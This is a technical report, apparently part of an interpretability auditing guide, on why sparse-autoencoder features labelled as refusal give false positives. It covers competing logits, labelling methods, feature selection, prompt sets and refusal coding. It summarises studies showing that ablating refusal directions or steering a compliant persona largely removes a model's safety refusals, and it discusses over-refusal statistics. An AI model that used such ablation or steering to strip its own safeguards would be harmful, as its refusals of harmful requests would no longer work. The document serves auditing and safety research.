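At its last layer, a model gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Many parts of the model contribute to each score. A refusal feature can therefore be correctly labelled, in that it makes a refusal more likely, and still have no visible effect because other contributions are larger.

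Suppose that an invented model has only two possible first tokens. "I" opens a refusal such as "I can't help with that", and "Here" opens an answer. A refusal feature adds 0.75 to the score of "I" for each unit of activation, and an instructions feature adds 1.2 to the score of "Here". A user asks which household cleaners are unsafe to mix. The refusal feature has an activation of 4 and the instructions feature has an activation of 5, so the scores are 0.75 × 4 = 3 for "I" and 1.2 × 5 = 6 for "Here". The probability of a refusal is

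$$P(\text{I}) = \frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{6}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{3}} \approx 0.047$$

| Case | Refusal activation | Instructions activation | Score of "I" | Score of "Here" | Probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner question | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4.7% |
| Cleaner question, refusal feature ablated | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Cleaner question, instructions feature ablated | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 95.3% |
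| A different question | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 85.8% |

The refusal feature makes a refusal about 19 times more likely on the cleaner question, yet the model still answers 95% of the time. On the other question, the refusal feature has the same activation, but the model usually refuses. No threshold on the refusal feature alone could separate the two cases, because they differ only in the other feature.

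Repeated sampling can reveal a refusal signal that was outweighed, but the auditor may need many samples. If the auditor drew 20 answers to the cleaner question, there would be a 38% chance that none began with "I". If the model always chose the most likely token, the auditor would never see a refusal.

Real models have thousands of possible tokens, and the first token of a response does not determine whether the model refuses. To measure the balance between refusing and answering, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) scores one set of tokens that typically open refusals, including "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and another set that typically open answers, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step". The sets are approximate, since "I" also opens "I'd be happy to help".

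Some experiments have found parts of a model that suppress refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies a small fraction of attention heads in reasoning models that strongly reduce it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports ablating the heads responsible for the answer letter in multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised a measure of refusal from about 0.007 to 0.05. Refusal was still unlikely after the ablation, and the effect was smaller in Qwen3-8B.

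Features that favour an answer can also be active when the model declines to give one. On the Batkin question, features related to sport pushed Claude 3.5 Haiku towards naming a sport, but it apologised instead. An auditor who relied on those features would have wrongly predicted that it would name one. Features are commonly active without determining the output, and refusal features differ only in that this looks more alarming.

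When a model complies even though a refusal feature is active, the features that outweigh it may be harder to recognise in a ranking. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that wrong answers have no counterpart to the feature that produces a refusal's opening token. A search through all 32,768 features found only cues about topic, phrasing and the format of an attempt, and no general marker of commitment to an answer. If other models are similar, an auditor may see a conspicuous refusal label at the top of the ranking, while the features that outweigh it have unremarkable labels about formatting.

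If a refusal signal is present but outweighed, an auditor would expect it to be active just before the answer begins, alongside features that favour answering. Some resampled answers would be refusals, and a small change of wording might be enough to make the model refuse. The signal may also return later in the answer, since Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes began to comply with a harmful request and then declined at the start of the next sentence. Of the causes considered so far, this one is the most informative about the model's disposition. The feature's label is a false positive for the answer the auditor read, but the model may be close to refusing, which is still not sandbagging.

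### Several refusal directions, and the question of tone

The experiments above mostly treat refusal as one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma-2-9b-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The kinds included hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, and professional advice the model is unqualified to give. For each kind, they contrasted at least 32 prompts that called for non-compliance with the same number of harmless ones.

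The 11 directions varied widely in how similar they were to each other. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92. One of the general safety directions had a similarity of 0.51 with the direction for unqualified advice and only 0.13 with the one for incomplete requests. Yet steering strongly along any of the 11 had much the same effect on whether the model refused. On a test of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, Gemma refused at least 98% of the harmful ones and 88% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused. Some directions produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

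To explain this, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 SAE features in Gemma that best separated the two sides for each kind of refusal. At layer 20, 517 features were on all 11 lists. They propose that refusals use a common core of features plus many others that carry a particular style or subject. The useful core is probably smaller than 517 features, since a list of 1,000 drawn from so few prompts is likely to include some that are only slightly connected to refusing. But the proposal fits the steering results, and it implies that a feature can belong to a refusal direction because of how refusals sound.

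*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that refusals of harmful requests followed one consistent direction across tasks, and that ablating it reduced them from 68% to 20%. Mistaken refusals of harmless requests did not stand out along this direction and overlapped with prompts the model had answered. A feature tied to this direction might therefore miss some refusals of harmless requests, even if it also fires on requests the model answers.

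The persona a model adopts can determine whether it expresses a refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a compliant persona and gave it 313 prompts that it should refuse. Its refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Strengthening the refusal direction in an early layer had little effect, but doing so in a later layer raised the rate to 42.8%. The persona and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of −0.18, so they were far from exact opposites. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal, and that the persona blocks its expression in the later layers.

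Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%. This is the most striking result but the least informative, because the researchers had added the direction at that layer and so mostly cancelled their own intervention. Removing it two layers later is a better test. That restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left the rate at 1.6%. Under the compliant persona, 56% of the answers were degenerate, so the steering did more than make the model agreeable. The experiment also does not show how often an ordinary system prompt, such as one for a cheerful tutor, has a similar effect.

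One hypothesis is that careful answers and refusals may share a feature. Refusals usually mention risks in a polite, formal tone, as do many helpful answers about law or medicine. A feature for this style would rank high in any comparison of refusals with ordinary answers, because the two differ in style as well as in whether the model complies. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes the features that make up its refusal direction as register features, that is, features of tone and style. In the ranking that feature 57634 led, the second-ranked feature was for a careful, diplomatic tone. This is compatible with the hypothesis but does not confirm it, because these are two separate features that are active in the same logs.

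None of these results shows that a single feature is active in both careful answers and refusals. If such a feature exists, it should fire on warnings and qualifications in the model's own answer, and more weakly on a blunt refusal such as "No." It should also fire more weakly when the user asks for the same information without caveats and the model provides it. Strong activation on blunt refusals and none on careful answers would be evidence against this hypothesis.

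### A question about medication doses

These causes are most likely to mislead an auditor on ethically adjacent prompts, which are harmless requests that share a subject or wording with harmful ones. Models answer most of them. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 100 harmless prompts that matched harmful ones in theme, and the models refused between 1% and 16% of them. If a refusal-labelled feature fired on all 100, at least 84 of the activations would be false positives, assuming none of the answers were soft refusals.

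Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. The model gives the usual limit, warns that cold remedies may contain the same drug, and suggests asking a pharmacist. A refusal-labelled feature is active throughout. The experiments above did not trace this question, so the explanations below are inferences from their results.

Harm recognition would make the feature fire on the drug's name and on "how much", because those words also occur in questions about overdoses. The phrasing of the question may also matter. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) defines refusal triggers as the harmless wording left in a harmful training example after the harmful words are removed. Harmless queries that a model refused were closer to these triggers in its internal activations than harmless queries it accepted. "How much can an adult take" could be such a trigger, and the paracetamol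 question might activate the feature without being close enough to the trigger to cause a refusal.

If the model started from a default of "can't answer", the feature would fire at the template tokens, and more strongly if the user asked about a rare drug instead. It would also fire at the template tokens if competing signals were the cause, so its position can't distinguish the two explanations, but changing the purpose of the question might. If the user asked how much paracetamol would be dangerous, competing signals should produce a stronger push towards refusal and perhaps some actual refusals, while a default based on missing knowledge should hardly change.

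A feature for caution would fire later, on the warning about cold remedies and the suggestion to see a pharmacist. Such disclaimers also appear in refusals to give unqualified advice, one of the categories Joad and colleagues studied. But here the model has already given the dose, and the disclaimer makes the help safer to use.

More than one of these causes could make the feature fire on the same question. An auditor who looks only at the feature's mean activation over a pharmacology test cannot tell them apart, because the mean combines activations on the drug names, the template tokens and the warnings.

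## Why a feature's label can be wrong or too narrow

The causes described so far can produce false positives even when a feature's label is accurate. But many labels are inaccurate, because a language model writes them from a small sample of texts and the usual check on them is easy to pass. A refusal label can be both too narrow, because the feature also fires on texts the label does not fit, and too broad, because the feature does not fire on some texts the label does fit.

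### How automatic labelling works

In automatic labelling, a program collects the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and a language model describes them. To score the description, a language model uses it to predict which new passages activate the feature, and the program compares the predictions with the real activations.

Suppose a feature fires when an assistant warns about a danger to health or safety. Of 1,000 texts on which it fires, 950 are helpful answers containing a warning and 50 are refusals that explain a danger. The refusals activate it most strongly, perhaps because they discuss danger throughout. The labelling model receives the top 20 texts, all of them refusals, and labels the feature "The assistant refuses a dangerous request".

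A broader label, "The assistant warns about a risk", would fit the same 20 texts, but nothing in them suggests that the refusals are incidental. The scoring step may also miss the mistake. If it compares five of the texts that activate the feature most strongly with five random ones, such as recipes and football reports, both labels predict all ten correctly, even though the refusal label fits only 5% of the texts on which the feature fires.

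Each step can therefore favour a dramatic label. The first selects extreme examples, the second describes what is most conspicuous in them, and the third compares them with texts so different that almost any related label would pass. This is an inference from how the method works, as the studies below measure whether labels are accurate, not whether they are too alarming. There is also some pressure towards bland labels. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *FADE* that a common scoring method, in which a language model predicts the strength of each activation, tends to favour broad, high-level descriptions.

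### What a high score can hide

Researchers noticed the weakness of such scores before SAEs became common. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons, the individual units of a network, in the older model GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 labels from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The neurons fired on 64% of the tested sentences that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the texts on which they fired fitted those labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" failed to fire on a "Thursday" but fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

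The original scores did not predict which labels would be more accurate in the new test (the correlation was −0.1). Each of GPT-4's labels had been scored on ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The error would lower the score only if a random text contained "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%.

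SAE features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, so these error rates probably don't carry over. The problem with easy comparisons does. *FADE* therefore scores a label in four ways:

- Clarity measures whether texts written to fit the label activate the feature more than ordinary texts do.
- Responsiveness measures whether natural texts that contain the concept activate it more than those that don't.
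- Purity measures whether strong activations occur only on texts that contain the concept.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation can make the model write more about the concept.

Puri and colleagues applied these measures to published labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared all the sampled labels with the 10% that scored best on predicted activations. The best-scoring labels were only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Purity matters most for the false positives in this report, because a refusal label with low purity belongs to a feature that also fires strongly on things other than refusal.

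The same gap in the text collection can affect both a label and its score. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the collection, the labelling model will probably label the feature "Tom", and this overly broad label will get a perfect score. In a test on features with known patterns, about half the descriptions were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

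### Labels from strong activations, audits with weak ones

Auditors often see a feature activate far more weakly than it did on the texts used to label it. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating texts fitted the label of each of four features. Texts that activated a feature strongly fitted its label very well, but the fit worsened as the activation weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, activated weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. The researchers chose these four features because they were straightforward to interpret, so a typical feature's label may fit worse.

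Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations for weak activations, including that activation strength represents the model's confidence that a concept is present, or that a feature responds weakly to related ideas. The SAE may also separate concepts imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong. The explanation matters to an auditor because a weak activation of a refusal feature could indicate a possible refusal or just a topic that often comes up in refusals.

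The researchers were not very worried about weak activations, because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. That is reasonable when studying one strong activation, but a ranking by total activation adds up many weak ones. A feature that fires at 0.5 on each of 600 logs has the same total, 300, as one that fires at 10 on only 30 logs. An auditor should therefore compare a feature's activations in the audit with the highest ones on its dashboard before relying on its label.

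A feature's meaning can change a lot between its strongest and weaker activations. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that fires most strongly on texts about nuclear weapons and more weakly on texts about international conflict in general. Another feature fires most strongly on the Space Shuttle and more weakly on unrelated things with similar names, including the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. A feature that fires most strongly on refusals of unethical requests could fire more weakly on ordinary discussions of ethics.

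*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that labels scored significantly better when the labelling model saw examples from the whole range of a feature's activations instead of only the strongest ones. Adding more examples helped less. Increasing their number from 10 to 40 raised one score from 0.71 to 0.74, and with 60 it was 0.73.

### Labels that leave out a feature's effect

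A label based on activating texts describes what activates a feature, not what the feature makes the model do. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) explains that these are separate properties, because the first depends on the SAE's encoder and the second on its decoder.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about business competition but promotes the concept of war. Its inputs and outputs together suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would suggest alone. The researchers also tested how well labels describe a feature's effects. They steered a model with the labelled feature and with two random ones, then asked a second model which of the three sets of output matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one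 group of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, the second model chose correctly 49.2% of the time when labels were based on the most activating texts, and 56.5% when they were based on the tokens a feature promotes. Labels based on both did better, but many still failed.

A label can reliably describe a feature's inputs without making the feature's effect much clearer. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that labels described inputs most reliably at a model's first layer, where they scored 0.96 on two measures. The relation between inputs and effects was clearest at layer 24, where it scored 4.28, compared with 3.94 at the first layer.

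A quick way to check a feature's label is to look at which output tokens the feature promotes. If a refusal-labelled feature promotes "sorry" and "cannot", its label has some support. The check is more useful in late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng found that almost no features in the earliest layers promoted a coherent group of tokens, but over half did in the final layer. A list of unrelated tokens doesn't rule out an effect on refusal, because later layers may use the feature in ways the list cannot show.

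### Features with the same label

A label can be accurate and still fit many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. On average, knowing only a feature's label left as much uncertainty about which feature it was as a choice among about seven features.

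These figures may overstate the problem for an auditor who uses one SAE. The 101 features came from 18 layers, and the most common labels all concern grammar, so the collection is probably not typical of a whole dictionary. McCann expects automatic labels to collide at least as often, because labelling models have less time and evidence than experts, but did not test this.

Similar labels can also mislead auditors into treating different features as interchangeable. In the auditing game, features 57634 and 49939 both had refusal labels, but in some of the rankings one was near the top and the other was outside the top ten. A report that "the refusal feature" was active would hide this difference, so auditors should give the feature's number and the SAE it came from.

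Ordinary scoring methods test each feature separately, so they don't penalise labels that several features share. McCann proposes comparing features that tend to fire on the same texts. A judge sees one feature's label and two texts, one where only that feature fires and one where only the other does, and picks the text that matches the label. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge will be right only about half the time.

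### Features that miss texts fitting their label

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested how reliably features activate on texts similar to those known to activate them. The researchers gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They left out the feature's label because, in early trials, including it made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. Judging from samples, they thought some labels were too general.

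In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the tested features had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Poor sensitivity was therefore uncommon among features with high-scoring labels, but it did occur. The researchers excluded rare features and those that needed long passages to fire, so the tested features may have been simpler than usual.

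They also checked whether the new passages were bad imitations. Raters who didn't know where the passages came from judged 79% of those that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples. The raters judged 83% of genuine examples the same way, so the failures were mostly due to the features.

A larger SAE doesn't solve this, because average sensitivity fell as the number of features grew. One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one. For example, a feature for mathematics may stop firing on algebra once the SAE has a separate feature for algebra. A general refusal feature could similarly miss refusals about weapons or medical advice if the SAE has more specific features for these. Its failure to fire would be weak evidence that the model is not refusing, even if the feature also fires on many harmless answers.

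### How researchers choose refusal features

Researchers who study a refusal feature must first pick it out of thousands. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from one example in which a user asks how to hack into a secure computer and the assistant apologises and declines. They kept the features that were active on at least five tokens of the reply, then chose the one that worked best for steering.

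A feature for apologies or computer security could pass the first step, but the steering step gives better evidence. On the XSTest prompts, steering Qwen3-4B with the chosen feature raised refusals of unsafe requests from 68.5% to 95.0%, and of safe ones from 3.2% to 51.6%. The feature seems able to cause refusals, but He and colleagues counted any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal, so a feature that made the model more apologetic could also have raised the figures. Steering also doesn't show how often the feature activates without steering when the model answers a request.

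Other researchers choose features that are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, made this comparison to study refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They kept 75 features, out of 12,288, whose mean activation differed by more than 0.1 between the two kinds of prompt. Twenty-five of these were more active on harmful prompts and 50 on harmless ones.

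The model answered rather than refused 37.3% of the harmful prompts in the researchers' collection. A feature that fired on every harmful prompt and no harmless one would therefore have passed this selection easily, despite firing on many prompts the model answered. When the researchers later compared activations with refusals, stronger activation of one feature for requests about religious and ethnic groups was associated with fewer refusals.

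The labels for these features had a reasonable mean accuracy rating of .766 out of 1 in a random sample of 25. Habibi and colleagues rated each label by how well it covered the topics in the feature's 50 most activating prompts. The ratings therefore provide little evidence about whether the labels fit weaker activations, and none about whether the model refused.

The researchers' labelling instructions may also have encouraged labels about harm. They told the labelling model that the SAE came from a safety-focused dataset and whether the feature was more active on harmful or harmless prompts. But they also asked the model what the feature does not fire on and told it to mark doubtful labels as weak. They then checked the labels by hand, which an auditor scanning thousands of features can't do.

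Neither selection method involves checking whether the model answered any requests while the feature was active, which is what an auditor most needs to know. Choosing features by association also has a more general problem, because how a feature's activation varies with a behaviour does not, in general, determine what happens when someone changes the feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* and give an example, selected afterwards, in which a model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

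### How the SAE's training text matters

A refusal label can be accurate only if the feature represents refusal, and an SAE may not have such a feature. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a concept has its own feature depends closely on how often it appears in the training text. They estimate that an SAE would need about a billion working features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

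Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent*, tested how training data affects what an SAE learns about refusal. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, using the Pile, which includes a lot of web text, for one and real chatbot conversations for the other. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens.

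The SAE trained on conversations had a feature that fired mainly on the template tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The most similar feature in the SAE trained on the Pile often fired on or around harmful words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The researchers interpret it as a coarser feature for references to harm. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single feature from the conversation SAE did. Ablating the best conversation feature was also more effective at preventing refusals.

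Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, while text that mentions harm is more common. An SAE trained on such text may therefore learn a feature for harm in general. If an auditor looked at that feature's top texts in a set of refused requests, "refusing a harmful request" would seem a good label, but the feature would fire on any answer about bombs, including answers that aren't refusals.

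The results come from one very small model, with one SAE for each collection of text. Even the better feature is ambiguous, because the researchers describe it as firing both before refusals and at the end of harmful requests. In the texts that activate it most, a refusal usually follows the harmful request, so telling the two descriptions apart would require testing the feature on harmful requests that the model answers.

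SAEs trained on conversations can also produce false positives. Goodfire trained the SAE containing feature 57634 on conversations, so a lack of chat data probably doesn't explain that false positive. A lack of chat data is more likely to affect the SAEs that He and colleagues used, which were trained on educational web pages even though the models were trained to follow instructions.

### Relabelling a feature

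An auditor can test a refusal label by writing a rival and comparing the two:

1. Collect texts on which the feature fires, with equal numbers from each quarter of its activation range. Include some from the audit itself, and set half aside for scoring.
2. Add near misses, which are texts that fit the label or closely resemble the activating texts but don't activate the feature.
3. Write a plainer rival label that fits the texts just as well, such as one about the topic or the tone.
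4. Have a language model that wrote neither label use each one to predict which of the set-aside texts and near misses activate the feature. Report the results for each group of texts separately.

Most of this is already practical at scale. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure that labels each feature using up to ten of the texts that activate it most strongly and five from each quarter of its activation range. It then scores the label on different articles, using up to 50 texts that activate the feature, 50 random texts that don't, and 50 that activate a similar feature but not this one. Two language models write labels and test each other's.

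The table below applies the steps to the invented feature for warnings about health or safety. All 50 of its refusals are among the 250 activating texts in the top quarter, so a sample of 25 from that quarter would contain about five refusals. The last two columns give the number of correct predictions.

| Texts for scoring | Feature fires | "Refuses a dangerous request" | "Warns about a risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
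| 100 activating texts, 25 from each quarter | Yes | 5 | 100 |
| 100 random texts | No | 100 | 100 |
| 20 blunt refusals with no warning | No | 0 | 20 |
| 20 warnings about losing unsaved work | No | 20 | 0 |
| All 240 texts | | 125 (52%) | 220 (92%) |

Both labels predict every random text correctly, so those texts can't show which label is better. The activating texts show that the refusal label is far too narrow, and the blunt refusals show that it is also too broad. The rival label wrongly includes warnings about unsaved work, so the auditor could narrow it to "The assistant warns about a danger to health or safety", which would predict all 240 texts correctly.

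For feature 57634, plausible alternative labels would mention hacking or a formal explanation of limits. The near misses should include requests about hacking that the model answers and refusals on unrelated subjects. If the refusal label still scores highest, it has passed a much harder test than usual. Even then, the score measures only how well the label predicts when the feature fires, and McCann notes that SAEs trained on networks with random weights can get similar label scores.

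## Measuring whether the feature predicts refusals

An auditor also needs to know how often the model refuses when the feature fires. To find out, the auditor runs the model on a set of prompts and compares the feature's activations with the model's answers.

The feature's activation and the refusal verdict should come from the same run. A model that samples its answers may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, and always taking the most likely token doesn't fully prevent this. When Zhang and colleagues repeated runs that always took the most likely token on identical prompts, between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed, because tiny numerical differences altered a token and the text that followed.

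### Building the prompt set

The test set needs harmful requests that the model clearly refuses, ordinary requests that it clearly answers, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The harmless lookalikes matter most because they help distinguish a feature that tracks refusal from one that tracks alarming words.

A set with no refusals cannot validate a refusal label. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that occur when the model refuses, so without refusals it is zero if the feature fires at all. It would be 0/1 for an excellent refusal feature that misfired once and 0/600 for a useless one that fired on all 600 prompts. Sensitivity, the share of refusals in which the feature fires, would be undefined (0/0). The test logs on which feature 57634 ranked first contain no refusals, so they can't show whether the feature fires more when the model refuses.

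A set in which the model refuses everything can't show whether a feature predicts refusals, because every feature that fires at all has a precision of 100%. Zhang and colleagues came close to this situation when they replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes and told the model that the text was encoded. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 99 of 100 harmful requests and 99 of 100 harmless requests on matching themes. In plain text, it had refused 92 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones. On the encoded prompts, a feature that responded only to Cyrillic letters would have had a precision of 99% as a refusal detector.

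Much of that change came from the wrapper around the request. When the researchers wrapped plain-text requests in the same announcement of an encoding, the model refused 83 of the 100 harmless ones. An auditor should therefore check the feature with the audit's template and system prompt, and look at the refusal rate on harmless prompts before computing anything else.

Several public prompt sets include safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, along with unsafe versions that change as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". If a feature fires equally on both versions but the model refuses only one, the feature is probably responding to the word "kill". *OR-Bench* (2024) uses automatically generated prompts and counts a refusal as over-refusal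 if a safe and plausible answer was possible, such as when a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents two newer sets, XSB and MS-XSB. XSB marks the words in each prompt likely to cause a refusal, so an auditor can check whether the feature fires on exactly those words. MS-XSB places its prompts in conversations whose context, such as a game or an ethics class, makes them harmless.

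| Prompt set | Harmless lookalikes | Harmful prompts | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 200 | Single English questions |
| OR-Bench | 80,000, with a harder subset | A separate toxic set | Single prompts in 10 categories |
| XSB | 340 | 240 | Single prompts of 12 types |
| MS-XSB | 600 | None | 30 conversations of 20 prompts |

For larger or more specialised sets, *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) describes FalseReject, with 16,000 queries that only seem toxic, and *BioTIER* (2026) describes FORTRESS, which pairs adversarial prompts about weapons and crime with harmless counterparts.

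The size of a prompt set matters less than the number of refusals it produces from the model under audit. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design, five times each. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the model in which feature 57634 ranked first, had the lowest rate, about one refusal in 700 answers. It also refused only 1 of 75 times on a separate set of prompts that any well-aligned model should decline. The system prompt told every model to answer as completely as possible, which may have contributed to these low rates. With so few refusals, these prompts could not have tested feature 57634's label. XSB could have, because Llama 3.3 at least partly refused about 84% of its unsafe prompts, or about 200 prompts.

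A short pilot run will show whether refusals or compliant answers are rare, and the auditor can then add prompts that produce the rarer outcome. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) combines 1,946 prompts from five collections, then adds 500 borderline prompts from OR-Bench because some models refused so many of the originals.

The harmful and harmless prompts should also be alike in other respects. In the collection that Zhang and colleagues used, harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and harmless ones 74, so a feature that activates on long prompts would have appeared to weakly predict refusal. To avoid this problem, Weidener and colleagues grouped prompts in threes that set the same task for a harmless, a borderline and a dangerous protein, then checked that length and technical vocabulary did not indicate the risk level.

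### Coding the outputs

A person or program must then decide which answers are refusals. Earlier work on refusal inside models mostly used phrase matching. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gave an answer a refusal score of 1 if it contained any phrase from a list of typical refusal wording, and 0 otherwise. The researchers noted that this method catches memorised refusals but does not show whether an answer is coherent or harmful, so they also used a second model to score harmfulness.

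Röttger and colleagues compared phrase matching with hand coding and with GPT-4 as a judge. The table gives refusals as a percentage of prompts. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for full refusals and the second is for partial ones, in which the model both refuses and answers.

| Model and prompts | Hand coding | Phrase matching | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, safe prompts | 6.4 + 2 | 13.2 | 6.4 + 0 |
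| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt, safe prompts | 38 + 21.6 | 48.4 | 30.4 + 5.6 |
| Mistral 7B without a safety prompt, unsafe prompts | 23.5 + 12.5 | 7.5 | 26.5 + 1 |

Phrase matching found too many refusals in GPT-4 and far too few in Mistral, whose refusals used other words. The judge counted full refusals more accurately in these cases but missed most partial ones.

Phrase-matching errors are especially dangerous when an auditor tests a feature, because the feature may make the same errors. A user asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, and the answer began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". Phrase matching counted it as a refusal. A feature for apologies would probably fire on it too, and the auditor would record a correct prediction even though GPT-4 hadn't refused.

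Model judges have improved since 2023, though they still need checking. Weidener and colleagues had three models from different companies label each answer and took the majority verdict. On 150 answers, the majority verdict and phrase matching agreed 97.3% of the time about whether the model had refused. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that phrase matching had missed. Phrase matching can evidently do well when refusals are formulaic.

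Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with two models from other developers and found disagreements of about 4 to 5% in each direction. Errors at that rate matter a great deal when refusals are rare. If a model refuses 10 of 1,000 prompts and the judge wrongly codes 4% of the other answers as refusals, the auditor gets about 40 false refusals and 10 real ones. In that situation, reading every coded refusal and a sample of the other answers by hand is worthwhile.

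Zhang and colleagues also found a systematic error in the judge's labels. They had told the judge to count an answer as a refusal if it only repeated the request. When they gave the judge encoded text with no answer, it returned "refusal" every time. They therefore recalculated their results without the answers that only repeated the request, and discarded any results that changed too much.

Judges' instructions also define refusal differently. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, the judge for open factual questions counts "I don't know" as a refusal. That suits a study of missing knowledge, but it would make a "can't answer" feature look like a good detector of safety refusals. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses a judge that labels refusal and harm separately, and notes that an answer can neither refuse nor comply.

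Soft refusals are the easiest to miss. The classifier in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) sorted answers into refusing, hedging and engaging. Anthropic's models often responded to worrying prompts by directing the user to support services. The classifier coded these answers as engaging, although they did not do what the user had asked. An auditor using those codes would record false positives for a feature that had correctly detected that the model was withholding help.

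The scale that Weidener and colleagues use has five levels, and it found the following across all their models:

| Level | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Does the task without restrictions | 52.8% |
| Partial compliance | Does the task but leaves out substantial parts, with caveats | 15.8% |
| Indirect refusal | Deflects, or does a different or narrower task | 1.1% |
| Direct refusal | Openly declines | 29.1% |
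| Non-responsive | Off-topic, cut off or empty for other reasons | 1.3% |

Partial compliance and indirect refusal together are close to what an auditor means by soft refusal. This study defines its headline refusal rate in two ways: the methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive answers, while the results section counts direct and indirect refusals. The two totals are almost equal here (30.4% and 30.2%), but they could differ a lot for another model. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses a third definition, counting partial refusals as refusals and partial compliance as compliance.

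It is safest to code open and soft refusals separately and calculate precision twice. Suppose a feature fires on 100 prompts, and the model openly refuses 10, softly refuses 30 and fully answers 60. The precision is 10% for open refusals and 40% for refusals of either kind, and readers of the audit need both figures. Whoever codes the answers should not see the activations, which could influence the coding. This method cannot detect deliberately wrong answers.

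### Fixing the measurement in advance

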